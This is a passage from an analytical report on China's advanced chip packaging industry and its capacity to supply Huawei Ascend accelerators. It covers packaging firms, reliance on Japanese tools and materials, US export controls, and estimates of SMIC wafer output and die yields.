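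Some XDFOI work may take place at JCET's other plants, so the total could exceed 204 million yuan. That figure is consistent with the 2024 market count, which leaves at most 370 million yuan for all of SJSemi's mainland rivals combined. But that limit wouldn't cover XDFOI if the consultancy counted it as ordinary fan-out packaging.

JCET's revenue from computing electronics rose by 42.6% in 2025, to about 8.3 billion yuan, and JCET (2026) reports a further 40.4% rise in the first half of 2026. But much of this revenue could come from memory and ordinary processors. JCET doesn't report memory as a separate segment, and its SanDisk Semiconductor plant in Shanghai, which packages memory, had 3.6 billion yuan of revenue in 2025.

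JCET's largest new investment will come too late for the next two Ascend generations. In June 2026 it announced a 7.8 billion yuan plant in Shanghai's Lingang district, and in July it set up a subsidiary with 4 billion yuan of registered capital to carry out the project. According to *China Prepares for the Next Chip Shortage* (Bork, 2026), the plant's planned products include dense redistribution wiring, very fine bumping and large multi-die packages, and its first phase should start operating in the second half of 2028. Until then, JCET's extra 2.5D output has to come mainly from Jiangyin.

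### What Tongfu learned from AMD

Tongfu (通富微电) owns 85% stakes in two packaging plants, in Suzhou and Penang, Malaysia, which it bought from the American chip designer AMD. Tongfu's *2025 年年度报告* (2026) describes the company as AMD's main packaging and testing supplier, handling more than 80% of the relevant products.

Tongfu has packaged server processors for AMD, which was early to build them from several dies placed side by side on a package substrate. That experience would carry over to the on-substrate step for an Ascend. Tongfu says it has developed very large multi-die flip-chip packages and put them into volume production, together with a cooling solution. It also claims that its Suzhou plant has the best yield among packaging and test firms for large multi-die products with an indium sheet, a soft metal layer that carries heat from the dies to the lid.

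Tongfu doesn't have to bond dies to a silicon interposer for these packages. AMD also buys advanced packaging from TSMC, and 证券时报's *电子封装重要会议即将召开 行业扩产潮升温* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, lists AMD among the customers that have reserved most of TSMC's capacity. So Tongfu could become very good at the second half of 2.5D assembly through its partnership with AMD without learning to bond dies to an interposer, which is the first half.

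Tongfu's annual report describes no silicon-interposer production at the company. The closest research project it lists is dense packaging for high-performance multi-die chips, meant to combine older chip processes with advanced packaging. Huawei needs that combination, but the project was still in development at the end of 2025. Tongfu also has a project in Nantong for what it calls "2D+" packaging. The building had passed its fire-safety inspection by mid-2025, a step that comes well before volume production.

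The Penang plant made more progress in 2025. It passed validation for a multi-die package with 3-nanometre chips and began bumping and wafer testing in October. But it serves overseas markets, while Suzhou concentrates on customers in China, so Suzhou is the more plausible of the two for Chinese accelerators.

Press reports have also linked Tongfu to the packaging of Chinese HBM, but its annual report is weak support for this. The report says Tongfu finished developing a memory package with a high stack of dies for a customer's product plan. Ordinary memory packages can also contain tall stacks, with thin wires connecting the edges of the dies, and the description doesn't mention the TSVs or microbumps that HBM needs. If Tongfu does make HBM stacks, that would increase the supply of a scarce part but not the capacity to attach it to an Ascend die.

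### Do foreign customers make them cautious?

Neither company has publicly said that it avoids work for Huawei, but Tongfu could lose a great deal by taking it. Its largest customer, almost certainly AMD, paid it 14.6 billion yuan in 2025, which was 52% of its revenue and about six times the value of mainland China's whole 2.5D market in 2024. Tongfu's two former AMD plants made a combined net profit of 1.45 billion yuan, while the whole group made 1.38 billion, so the rest of the company lost money overall.

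If the US government put Tongfu on the Entity List, as it did Quliang, AMD would probably have to move its orders elsewhere. AMD also sells AI accelerators and still owns 15% of the Suzhou plant, so the plant is an awkward place to package a competitor's chips.

Tongfu might take the work anyway. Customers in China provided a third of its revenue in 2025, and two of its directors come from the firm that manages the state's chip investment fund. The former AMD plants' revenue was about 2.8 billion yuan more than Tongfu's largest customer paid it, so the plants probably have other customers already, though some of the difference may be sales within the group. Tongfu could also give Huawei's orders to one of its other factories in Nantong or Hefei. That would keep the work out of the former AMD plants, but it might not protect the parent company from sanctions.

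JCET is less dependent on one customer, but its foreign business is also large. Its Singapore-based subsidiary STATS ChipPAC and its Korean unit together reported about 12.7 billion yuan of revenue in the first half of 2025, compared with 18.6 billion for the whole group, though some of the 12.7 billion may be double-counted between units. Bork, citing the Chinese press, writes that JCET hopes to win 2.5D orders that leading foreign foundries are too busy to take. Sanctions would put those orders at risk.

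JCET has close ties to China's state-backed chip industry. State-owned China Resources controls it, and a JCET filing from December 2025 lists routine dealings with SMIC's Beijing fab, the memory maker CXMT and the interposer developer Huajin. These links would make it easier for JCET to join a domestic supply chain for Ascend, but they don't show that it has, because the companies could be buying other services from each other.

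Taken together, this suggests that both firms would want either a large, lasting order or political backing before taking on visible work for Huawei.

### Huatian, Silicon Integrity and the rest

Huatian, China's third-largest packaging company, is building a second phase of its advanced packaging base for about 10 billion yuan. Liao writes in *Inside China's Advanced Packaging Rush* that one aim is to speed up mass production of 2.5D packages for processors and AI chips. The wording suggests Huatian wasn't yet making many of them. Bork also reports a 3 billion yuan expansion in Nanjing that includes packaging for HBM.

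Silicon Integrity is much smaller but gives more detail about its three processes, FOCT-R, FOCT-S and FOCT-L. The letters match TSMC's: R for organic interposers, S for silicon interposers and L for silicon bridges. The organic version is in batch production, though the company has given both 2024 and 2025 as the date it reached that stage. The other two have passed only internal validation. In early 2026 Silicon Integrity was in talks with several Chinese GPU designers and expected to start making samples for them in the second half of the year, so reaching volume production before late 2027 would be fast.

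The company's finances could also hold it back. In 2025 its revenue was 1.01 billion yuan, its production costs exceeded revenue by 18%, and its total loss was 483 million yuan. A large Ascend order would help fill its lines, but the company would first have to pay for equipment and prove it could work with expensive dies and memory.

Two other companies have announced plants. Forehope plans to spend 10.3 billion yuan over eight years near Ningbo on four types of production line, including one for 2.5D. Its target markets are AI processors for devices, car chips and analogue chips, not data-centre accelerators. Hefei-based Union Semiconductor began a project of at least 7.5 billion yuan in Shanghai on 13 July 2026. The project targets AI servers and high-performance computing, so it is closer to what Huawei needs.

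A foundry could also do the packaging itself. SMIC is the obvious candidate because it reportedly makes silicon interposers already, and dies are bonded to the interposers before the wafer is cut. However, no capacity figure has been published for such a line, and if Liang and Yeh's account covers Ascend, the current supply may already include SMIC's output.

### Is the sector building too much?

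Chinese companies announced nearly ten large packaging projects between May and July 2026, worth a total of about 40 billion yuan, according to figures from the technology site Pandaily that Bork cites. The true total may be higher, because the projects in Bork's article add up to 33.6 billion yuan and the two plants SJSemi started in May and June would add another 19.8 billion.

When an investor brought up the risk of a surplus in September 2026, SJ Semiconductor replied that it makes products to order and plans partly from its customers' forecasts. That lowers the company's own risk but doesn't rule out an industry-wide surplus. A chip designer looking for a second supplier may give similar forecasts to several packagers, and each may then build for the same orders.

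SJSemi's figures give a rough estimate of the sales the new plants need. The company spent 12.3 billion yuan on long-term assets between 2022 and mid-2025 and had revenue of 6.5 billion yuan in 2025, or about half a yuan for each yuan invested. At that rate, the JCET and Union Semiconductor plants in Shanghai, which together cost 15.3 billion yuan, would need annual sales of about 7.7 billion yuan.

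SJSemi's multi-die revenue was running at about 3.7 billion yuan a year in the first half of 2026. If demand grew from that level by 21% a year, Yole's forecast for the world market, it would reach 6.5 billion yuan in 2029. Even if the two Shanghai plants won all of the extra 2.8 billion yuan, it would fill little more than a third of their capacity. Investors therefore have good reason to ask whether there will be enough work, although the plants can make other products and Chinese demand may grow faster than the world average.

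Recent profits are mixed. SJSemi's net profit fell by about 16% year on year in the second quarter of 2026, while Tongfu expected its first-half profit to rise to between 1.6 and 1.8 billion yuan, roughly four times the previous year's. DIGITIMES's *Chinese OSAT earnings surge on AI packaging demand* (2026) reports that growth across five listed packagers was much more uneven once one-off items were removed. Tongfu's 2025 accounts show a fourth-quarter profit of 358 million yuan, but only 63 million without such items.

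Huatian warns investors that competition in packaging and testing is becoming fiercer. The warning is routine, but it is relevant here because Huatian plans to enter 2.5D packaging after SJSemi and JCET.

The best argument against a surplus is that AI companies outside China want more packaging than TSMC can supply. Bork cites reports that TSMC's CoWoS lines have been running above 120% of nominal capacity. Chinese firms could fill a lot of new lines if they won some of the orders TSMC can't meet. But foreign designers of advanced accelerators would have to trust Chinese plants with their most expensive parts, and SJSemi is at a disadvantage because it is on the Entity List. Larger packages would also reduce any surplus, because each one would use more of a wafer.

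China could have more packaging machines than it needs and still be short of finished accelerators. Liao lists interposer capacity, yield control and HBM integration among the country's remaining weaknesses, and more bonding machines wouldn't fix any of them.

### How much could serve Ascend by 2027?

Most announced projects have a budget but no published number of wafers. The table leaves out SJSemi and also Quliang, whose planned lines are due by June 2028.

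| Firm | 2.5D type | Maturity in 2026 | Announced expansion | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCET | Fan-out, probably organic (XDFOI) | Mass production by its own account, but apparently small | 7.8 billion yuan, Shanghai | First phase in second half of 2028 |
| Tongfu | Several dies on a substrate; denser multi-die packaging | Volume production; in development at the end of 2025 | 9.1 billion yuan across the company | 2026 |
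| Huatian | 2.5D, interposer type unclear | Preparing for mass production | About 10 billion yuan, second phase | – |
| Silicon Integrity | Organic; silicon and bridge | Batch production; internal validation | – | Samples for GPU designers from second half of 2026 |
| Union Semiconductor | Dense redistribution wiring ("HITS") | Project begun in July | At least 7.5 billion yuan, Shanghai | – |
| Forehope | 2.5D, interposer type unclear | Planned | 10.3 billion yuan, near Ningbo | Over eight years |

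JCET's subsidiary JCET Microelectronics is the best starting point for an estimate because its sales are known. It had sales of 204 million yuan in 2025. Most of that probably came in the second half, because JCET's new plants had no volume revenue in the first half, so its annual rate was about 400 million yuan. SJSemi may have earned up to 4,100 yuan for each Ascend it packaged in 2024. At that price, 400 million yuan would equal about 100,000 packages a year. If JCET Microelectronics' sales quadrupled by 2027, it could make about 400,000 a year.

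This equals roughly 340 to 1,340 wafers a month for packages the size of the 950DT, at 27 interposers per wafer and a 90% yield, compared with 16,000 for all uses at SJSemi's largest project.

The price is the weakest part of the estimate. At 1,600 yuan per package, the lower figure for SJSemi, the same sales would mean 250,000 to a million packages. But the calculation also assumes that all of the subsidiary's work is 2.5D and that Huawei gets all of it, which is unlikely. Silicon Integrity and Huatian might add some packages in late 2027, but probably not enough to change the range.

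JCET could be a useful second supplier if Huawei adapted a package to XDFOI, since even 400,000 packages would be about half of the Ascend shipments SemiAnalysis projected for 2025. Tongfu could help sooner by mounting and testing modules that SJSemi has already assembled. This would relieve SJSemi if those steps became its bottleneck, and Huawei wouldn't have to change the interposer.

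## Which foreign tools, materials and rules does Chinese packaging depend on?

Chinese 2.5D packaging depends most clearly on Japanese suppliers, which lead in wafer-thinning machines, substrate film and high-end moulding resin. American rules make purchases less certain for SJ Semiconductor (SJSemi), but they haven't stopped it from becoming China's largest 2.5D packager. Chinese substitutes exist for most steps, though some have only recently started receiving volume orders.

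### Why packaging was easier to build than advanced logic

Packaging needs much coarser patterns than chipmaking. SJSemi's organic interposers have lines 2 micrometres wide, about 100 times as wide as the finest wires on a 7-nanometre chip. Silicon interposers can have finer wiring, but an older chip factory can print it. Packagers therefore don't need the advanced lithography machines that China has most trouble buying. Li reports that SJSemi has turned to domestic lithography to expand its output.

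Making an interposer without transistors also avoids some of the processes in which Chinese toolmakers are weakest. One is ion implantation, which fires charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. In a 2026 reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (*审核问询函的回复*), the Tianjin toolmaker Hwatsing cites TrendForce estimates that Chinese-made implanters have less than 20% of the domestic market for mature chip processes and less than 5% for advanced ones.

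China is strong in polishing equipment, which interposer makers need. Hwatsing had shipped more than 1,000 polishing machines by April 2026 and says it wins over 90% of purchases at some leading Chinese chipmakers. It also says its machines are the reference tool on some Chinese lines for HBM and other advanced packaging.

China's older packaging industry helped too, since it already had experience with the later steps of 2.5D assembly.

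### Where foreign suppliers still lead

The table lists the usual leading suppliers for each step. Company filings show how far Chinese suppliers have replaced foreign ones in thinning and moulding, but there is less evidence for the other steps.

| Step or material | Leading foreign suppliers | Chinese alternatives | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Via etching and copper filling | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US) | AMEC, Naura, ACM Research's Shanghai unit | On sale; share of interposer work unclear |
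| Temporary bonding | EV Group (Austria), SUSS (Germany) | Smaller toolmakers | Unclear |
| Thinning | Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu (Japan) | Hwatsing | Volume orders since 2025 |
| Die bonding | Besi (Netherlands), ASMPT (Singapore) | Smaller toolmakers | Unclear |
| Hybrid bonding | EV Group, Besi | Piotech | On sale; SJSemi's process not yet in production |
| Inspection | KLA, Onto (US), Camtek (Israel) | Skyverse | On sale; Shanghai plant under construction |
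| Electrical test | Advantest (Japan), Teradyne (US) | Changchuan, SJSemi's own systems | SJSemi's high-power systems in trial production |
| Package substrates | Ibiden (Japan), Unimicron (Taiwan) | Shennan Circuits, Fastprint | Ability to supply the largest sizes unclear |
| Build-up film | Ajinomoto (Japan) | Several smaller suppliers | Early |
| Glass cloth | Nittobo (Japan) | Grace Fabric | Ability to supply the largest substrates unclear |
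| Moulding compound and underfill | Sumitomo Bakelite, Namics, Resonac (Japan) | Huahai Chengke | Small share of sales from advanced packaging |

Thinning is the best-documented weak point among the tools. Hwatsing ranks itself third in China, behind Disco and Tokyo Seimitsu. In 2025 it earned 121 million yuan from thinning machines and related grinding and cutting equipment, equal to 4% of the roughly 3 billion yuan it estimates the Chinese market for thinning machines to be worth.

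Hwatsing's position is improving quickly. At the end of May 2026 it had orders worth 603 million yuan for this equipment, including 39 thinning machines. If it delivered them all within the year, they would equal about 12% of the 5 billion yuan market it expected for 2026. Hwatsing had a motive to stress demand because it was seeking the exchange's approval for a share sale to fund more capacity, but orders and revenue are harder to exaggerate than a forecast.

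In mid-2026 SJ Semiconductor (SJSemi) still had Chinese grinding and cutting tools for multi-die packages at the trial-production stage, so foreign machines probably do most of its grinding and cutting for these packages. SJSemi is one of Hwatsing's main customers for reclaimed test wafers, which chip plants use to check their machines, but that doesn't mean it thins interposers on Hwatsing's equipment.

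Temporary bonding attaches the thin interposer to its carrier wafer in the same part of the process. A poor bond or a rough release can break the interposer. A packager therefore has to qualify the bonding machine, the adhesive and the thinning machine together, so replacing any one of them takes longer.

If SJSemi's interposers come from SMIC or another outside supplier, foundries have mostly handled the via etching. This could change because SJSemi is developing a "via-last" process, in which the manufacturer makes the vias after finishing the chip's circuits. By June 2026, SJSemi had spent 8.8 million yuan of a planned 107 million on the process, which was still at the debugging stage. Making its own vias would reduce SJSemi's dependence on foundries, but the company would need its own etching and copper-filling equipment.

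Die bonders matter for today's Ascends, while hybrid bonders matter more for Huawei's later plans. A solder microbump tolerates a small placement error because melted solder pulls the parts into line. Hybrid bonding uses no solder, so the parts must be placed more accurately, and their surfaces must be extremely flat and clean. Piotech sells machines that join whole wafers. Attaching individual dies is a separate problem, but a maker of large accelerators would often prefer it because it can test the dies first and leave out the bad ones.

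Inspection and testing depend partly on adapting equipment. SJSemi is developing its own high-power test systems and says it has also modified several of its main test machines and fixtures. These modifications help it keep using older foreign machines, although the core instruments may still be foreign.

### Resin and substrates

China's moulding compound industry is large but still weak at the top end. Huahai Chengke (2025), a Jiangsu company, told the Shanghai exchange that Japanese and American companies held a large share of the middle and high end of the market. It was replying about its plan to buy China's largest supplier of epoxy moulding compound, which sells under the Hysol brand. Huahai Chengke was itself the second-largest by shipments. Together the two expected to sell more than 25,000 tonnes a year, enough to rank second in the world.

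Products for advanced packaging made up 0.19% of Huahai Chengke's 2024 sales and 5.76% of its acquisition target's, which works out to about 28 million yuan of the two companies' combined revenue of roughly 800 million. Huahai Chengke's own advanced products had passed tests at some customers but had not reached commercial production.

The acquisition also included a Korean subsidiary with more advanced technology. The subsidiary's liquid moulding compound had passed a customer's reliability tests on four-layer HBM stacks, and the company was about to start joint tests on eight-layer ones. According to Huahai Chengke's Korean lawyers, ordinary packaging materials are not among South Korea's protected national technologies, so the subsidiary could transfer the know-how to China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend AI chip ecosystem scales up* reports that Huahai Chengke completed its purchase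 of a rival for about $255 million in November, and that Huawei owns 2% of Huahai Chengke. The stake gives Huawei an interest in a domestic resin supplier but is too small to give it control.

SJSemi had Chinese materials for its silicon 2.5D process in trial production in June 2026. Replacing a resin takes time even when a local product has the right basic properties, because the packager has to repeat the reliability tests. Resin shrinks as it hardens and expands when hot, so a new one can bend the package or strain its joints.

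Substrates are a harder problem because the dependence extends several tiers down the supply chain. A Chinese substrate maker may still buy its insulating build-up film from Ajinomoto and the glass cloth for the core from Nittobo. The cloth limits how much the substrate expands when heated, which matters most in large packages. A substrate 75 millimetres on a side uses 4.6 times as much film per layer as one 35 millimetres on a side, and large processors usually need more layers.

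These materials are also difficult to stockpile, because uncured film and moulding compound last only months, even in cold storage. Huawei could buy logic dies in advance and use them years later, but a packager needs regular deliveries of film and compound. An interruption in supply could therefore affect output sooner than a ban on new machines, unless the packager had already approved a substitute.

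### What the Entity Listing means for SJSemi

The US Commerce Department put SJSemi on the Entity List on 18 December 2020, when SMIC still owned most of it. That day's additions included SMIC and ten related semiconductor companies, according to JD Supra. American and foreign sellers need a licence to supply a listed company with anything "subject to" US export rules. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2020), this includes EAR99 items, which are ordinary goods with no specific export control.

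The listing therefore covers American spare parts and cleaning chemicals as well as advanced machines, but not everything SJSemi imports. A grinder made in Japan is subject to the US rules only in some cases, for example because of its American content or the American technology used to make it. SJSemi settles its purchases and sales in yen and euros as well as dollars and yuan, which is consistent with buying from Japan and Europe, though sales could account for some of the yen and euros.

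The listing's effect depends on how officials treat licence applications. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, most companies added that day faced a presumption of denial for all controlled goods. For SMIC, officials would presume denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and would judge everything else case by case. SJSemi probably got the same terms because it was part of the SMIC group. If so, applications for most bumping and packaging tools would be judged case by case, because those tools also work on older chips.

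SJ Semiconductor's half-year report describes two risks. Customers may still buy its services, but some could reduce their orders because of the listing. Its supply could also suffer if suppliers can't continue to obtain licences and local replacements arrive too slowly. The phrase "continue to obtain" suggests, but doesn't prove, that some suppliers have received licences.

The company is preparing for the second risk. It plans to spend 80 million yuan on a programme to qualify Chinese equipment and materials, and had spent 55 million by June 2026. Besides the grinding tools and 2.5D materials above, the programme covers materials for wafer-level packaging and an assessment of technologies that China doesn't control. Three of its five projects were in trial production and the other two were being debugged.

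The programme shows that SJSemi still has important replacements to qualify more than five years after its listing. It took only 4% of the company's spending on listed research projects in the first half of 2026, but that share doesn't measure how much Chinese equipment the company buys, because the cost of testing a machine is separate from that of equipping a factory with it.

### Controls on chipmaking equipment

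The rules that followed mainly targeted chip fabrication. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security recounts them in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). In October 2022 it restricted advanced AI chips, some chipmaking equipment and certain work by Americans that supported Chinese chipmaking. In October 2023 it tightened the limits on AI chips. In December 2024 it added controls on more equipment and on HBM, and extended US jurisdiction over some foreign-made tools.

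These controls can still affect packaging plants. The seller of an etching or deposition machine that the bureau has listed for chip fabrication may need a licence even if the buyer wants it for interposers. But the broadest restrictions apply to plants that make "advanced-node" chips, and a company that only bonds finished dies to an interposer does not clearly belong in that category.

A January 2025 rule added DRAM with more than 3,000 TSVs per die to the bureau's definition of advanced-node chips. A plant that makes these vias for HBM therefore faces more risk from export controls than one that attaches finished HBM stacks to an Ascend. The same rule added controls on parts and software that improve the resolution or alignment of deep-ultraviolet lithography machines. SMIC could need those for logic chips, but SJSemi doesn't need them to print 2-micrometre lines.

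### The foundry rule gives packagers a new role

The January 2025 rule also tried to stop Chinese companies from obtaining AI chips through misleading orders. The bureau had found that a foundry can't always tell how a customer will use a die after it leaves the factory. The customer may hire another company to package it, and contracts may forbid the foundry from analysing the design file.

From 2023, foundries were supposed to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a warning sign. A customer could hide the HBM by ordering bare dies and adding the memory elsewhere. TSMC's dies reportedly reached Huawei in much the same way, though the bureau's explanation doesn't name Sophgo.

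The new rule starts from the opposite assumption. It presumes that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or better is a controlled data-centre chip, and so needs a licence, unless someone the bureau trusts shows otherwise. This can happen in three ways:

1. The chip's designer has approved or authorised status.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted places, and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
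3. An approved packaging firm does the work and gives the same confirmation.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The bureau estimates the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the transistor density of its manufacturing process. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits roughly 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a 910B die of 666 square millimetres would have about 60 billion, twice the limit, without counting memory or a second die.

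The original list has 24 approved packaging firms, including TSMC, ASE, Amkor and Intel. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China can't join, because the bureau thinks they could face "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information". This excludes JCET and Tongfu, along with their plants in Singapore, South Korea and Malaysia.

The exclusion doesn't automatically end those companies' foreign business. AMD is an approved designer, so it can overcome the presumption without an approved packager, and Tongfu can still package its chips. The rule matters more to a small designer without that status, which now has a reason to choose ASE or Amkor over JCET.

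Under the published rule, until 13 April 2026 designers based in Taiwan and many US-allied countries could be authorised if they agreed to report information through their foundries. After that date they also had to apply for approved status, and their temporary authorisation would end 180 days after they applied. The change makes authorisation depend more on government vetting and on approved packagers.

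None of this does much to stop SJSemi from packaging dies made by SMIC. The foundry rule makes it harder for Huawei to get more dies from TSMC through another company, but it relies on foundries and packagers that cooperate with Washington.

### Would tighter packaging controls work?

SJ Semiconductor describes multi-die packaging as China's most practical way to build powerful chips with domestic processes, since limits on upstream technology hold back wafer fabrication. This is one of the best arguments for tighter controls. Huawei plans to make up for older transistors with bigger packages, so restricting only the transistors leaves it a way to keep improving its accelerators.

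Controls could also still affect new plants. SJSemi began two in 2026 and will need machines for them over the next few years. Controls would do more if imposed before it installs those machines than afterwards.

A common argument against restricting packaging tools is that they are too widely available for export controls to work. Asia Times calls Chinese packaging "relatively immune to US technology blocks". Several countries make the tools, and the same bumping or thinning machine can process chips for phones, cars or AI accelerators, so an exporter would struggle to tell which use a Chinese buyer intended.

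SJSemi's history supports this reply. Its revenue roughly quadrupled between 2022 and 2025, while it was on the Entity List. The listing may have raised its costs or delayed some purchases, but it clearly didn't prevent large-scale expansion. This is good evidence against relying on a US listing alone, but weaker evidence about what would happen if Japan and the Netherlands imposed similar restrictions, or if the US refused every licence.

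Japanese materials would be the more effective target, because fewer companies make them and packagers can't store them for years. A general ban would also hurt many businesses that have nothing to do with Ascend, including foreign chipmakers with factories in China. The American company Onsemi, for example, has plants in Leshan, Suzhou and Shenzhen, according to Huahai Chengke. Governments could instead ban sales only to named packagers, but those packagers might buy through other Chinese companies, as Huawei reportedly did with logic dies.

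Either kind of control would also give Chinese customers a stronger reason to accept local products that are not yet as good as foreign ones. Hwatsing's growing orders suggest this is already happening in thinning. Chinese suppliers have more time in hybrid bonding, because Ascend won't need the very fine version until 2030 at the earliest.

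## How many accelerators could Chinese logic production supply?

Chinese chip factories probably made enough logic dies in 2026 for 1.2 to 3.6 million Ascend packages with two compute dies each, up from roughly 0.7 to 1.3 million in 2025. For 2027 the range is about 1.6 to 4.8 million, or half that if the packages have four compute dies. These figures don't account for losses in packaging. The ranges are wide because SMIC doesn't publish how many advanced wafers it makes, how many of them go to Huawei or how many dies on each wafer work. The available numbers come from analysts, banks and anonymous industry sources.

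### What SMIC can print without extreme-ultraviolet light

SMIC's most advanced process in mass production is N+3. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use it for the Ascend 950 and 960, then probably to move to N+4 for the 970. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond the 5-nanometre class before the end of the decade.

The obstacle is lithography, the step that prints a chip's patterns with light. TSMC prints the finest patterns on its newest chips with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, but export controls keep EUV machines out of China. Richard Yu, head of Huawei's consumer business, said in September 2026 that Chinese manufacturers were still working towards EUV, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026). SMIC relies on deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, which can print lines that repeat about every 80 nanometres in one exposure, but the finest wires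 on a 7-nanometre chip repeat about every 40 nanometres.

SMIC therefore has to build up a single layer from several exposures, or print it once and use thin deposited films to double the number of lines. Each extra pass adds coating, etching and cleaning, and has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres. The extra passes create more defects and take up machine time. If an older process needs 60 exposures per wafer and a newer one needs 80 (made-up numbers), the same machines finish a quarter fewer wafers on the newer one.

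A count of lithography machines gives only a loose ceiling on output. According to industry sources in a March 2025 CSIS study, quoted on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki, SMIC had enough Dutch DUV machines for 85,000 wafers a month. But that total covers two plants, one of which concentrates on 14-nanometre chips, and moving the machines to finer processes would lower it.

SMIC also needs etching, deposition and inspection equipment to match. Wccftech reports that, according to CSIS's sources, the Chinese firms SiEn and Pensun and a Huawei fab in Dongguan had legally bought the kinds SMIC needed. SiEn and Pensun had told their American suppliers they would only make chips less advanced than 14 nanometres.

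SMIC can still buy some suitable lithography machines. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues note in the SemiAnalysis article *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that ASML's NXT:1980 can make 7-nanometre-class chips and that export rules allow it into China, including some SMIC plants. They add that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American controls six months late or never, which gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

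### How many advanced wafers does SMIC make?

Most published estimates for 2025 are between 45,000 and 50,000 wafers a month, but the most recent is less than half that. China Daily (2025) cites the investment bank Jefferies for the estimate of nearly 50,000. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei for the lower figure.

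| Estimator | Date | Advanced wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Industry sources quoted by CSIS | March 2025 | SMIC aiming for 50,000 at 7 nm by the end of 2025 |
| Jefferies | July 2025 | Nearly 50,000 at SMIC in 2025 |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 45,000 at SMIC by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei | February 2026 | Fewer than 20,000 in all of China, with a goal of 100,000 in one to two years |

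The agreement among the higher figures is weaker evidence than it seems. CSIS's figure is a target, and the Jefferies report may have taken its figure from SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis had already written that SMIC was expanding in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing and would reach nearly 50,000 wafers a month, and the Jefferies report gives the same number and the same three cities.

Nikkei may be counting wafers produced, while the others count what the installed machines could produce. A new line can run well below capacity for a year or more while engineers fix its problems. Nikkei's sources are also anonymous, but they were describing the present, whereas the higher numbers were forecasts.

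### Phones and other customers

Huawei's phone processors need the same wafers. Huawei says it has shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin processors since 2023 (Yicai Global, *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*, 2026). The Kirin 9020 is 137 square millimetres, so about 460 fit on a wafer. At the 70% yield that Epoch AI assumes, about 320 work. If every product used a chip like this, 100 million would take about 310,000 wafers, or almost 9,000 a month over three years.

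That is a fifth of the capacity that Patel and colleagues give for the end of 2025, but nearly half of Nikkei's figure. The estimate could be too high, because some Kirin chips are smaller. Future phones may need more wafers, since LogicFolding uses more of them per chip, as AsiaOne notes, and Yu plans to put folded chips in more phones.

Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share of its wafers because small phone chips made better business sense. That reason is weaker now. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that quotes for a 950PR card rose from about 60,000 yuan early in the year to more than 80,000. At the defect rate implied by a 70% Kirin yield, a wafer holds enough good dies for about 25 of these cards, which would sell for 2 million yuan. A wafer of phone chips supplies 320 phones, worth about 1.35 million yuan at Huawei's average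 price in China. These figures are selling prices, not profits, and both products contain a lot of expensive memory.

Other AI chip designers, such as Cambricon, also compete for SMIC's wafers. Xiaomi and Oppo mostly don't, because they can still have their phone processors made at TSMC. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei gets its network switches and server processors from TSMC through shell companies, which would leave more of SMIC's capacity for Ascend.

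### Fabs outside SMIC

Huawei has spent heavily on its own factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that it bought $7.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, and they cite reporting that fabs they believe to be Huawei's could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. That forecast now looks much too optimistic. Nikkei's figure for the whole country in February was under 20,000 wafers, and in October AsiaOne still described SMIC as the presumed maker of both the Kirin and Ascend chips.

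Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, is closer to adding supply. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Even 3,000 a month could supply dies for nearly a million Ascend 950s a year at a reasonable yield, but no public evidence links Hua Hong's line to Ascend.

### From a wafer to working accelerators

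A wafer holds about 80 of the 665-square-millimetre dies used in the 910B and 910C. At a 20% yield, 16 of them work, enough for eight 910Cs. A thousand wafers would therefore supply dies for 8,000 910Cs. If a quarter of the packages fail in assembly, as CSIS' sources said they did in early 2025, that leaves 6,000 working accelerators.

The table repeats the calculation with two higher yields, 30% and 50%. The 30% is Morgan Stanley's forecast for the end of 2025, reported in Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. The 50% is an upper limit, because 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* assumes a yield below 50%.

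| Yield | Good dies per wafer | 910Cs per thousand wafers | After losing a quarter in assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| 30% | 24 | 12,000 | 9,000 |
| 50% | 40 | 20,000 | 15,000 |

Wccftech reports that 50,000 wafers a month at a 20% yield would make 400,000 910Cs a month. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every 7-nanometre wafer goes to Ascend and that no package fails. Patel and colleagues overstate a similar figure when they write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would produce "millions" of Ascend dies a month. That many wafers hold only 1.6 million dies, including the bad ones. 3DTested puts the result at several million chips a year, which is consistent with the wafer count.

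Yields are low partly because the die is so large. If defects fall at random and any defect ruins a die, the share of good dies is:

**Yield = e^(−D × A)**

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. A 20% yield on a die of 6.65 square centimetres means about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect density, 38% of the 950's dies would work, because each is about 4 square centimetres. A wafer holds 143 of them, of which 54 would be good. At two dies each, a thousand wafers would therefore supply 27,000 950s, compared with 8,000 910Cs. A 950 does about two thirds as much 8-bit arithmetic as a 910C, so Huawei would get more than twice as much computing from each wafer.

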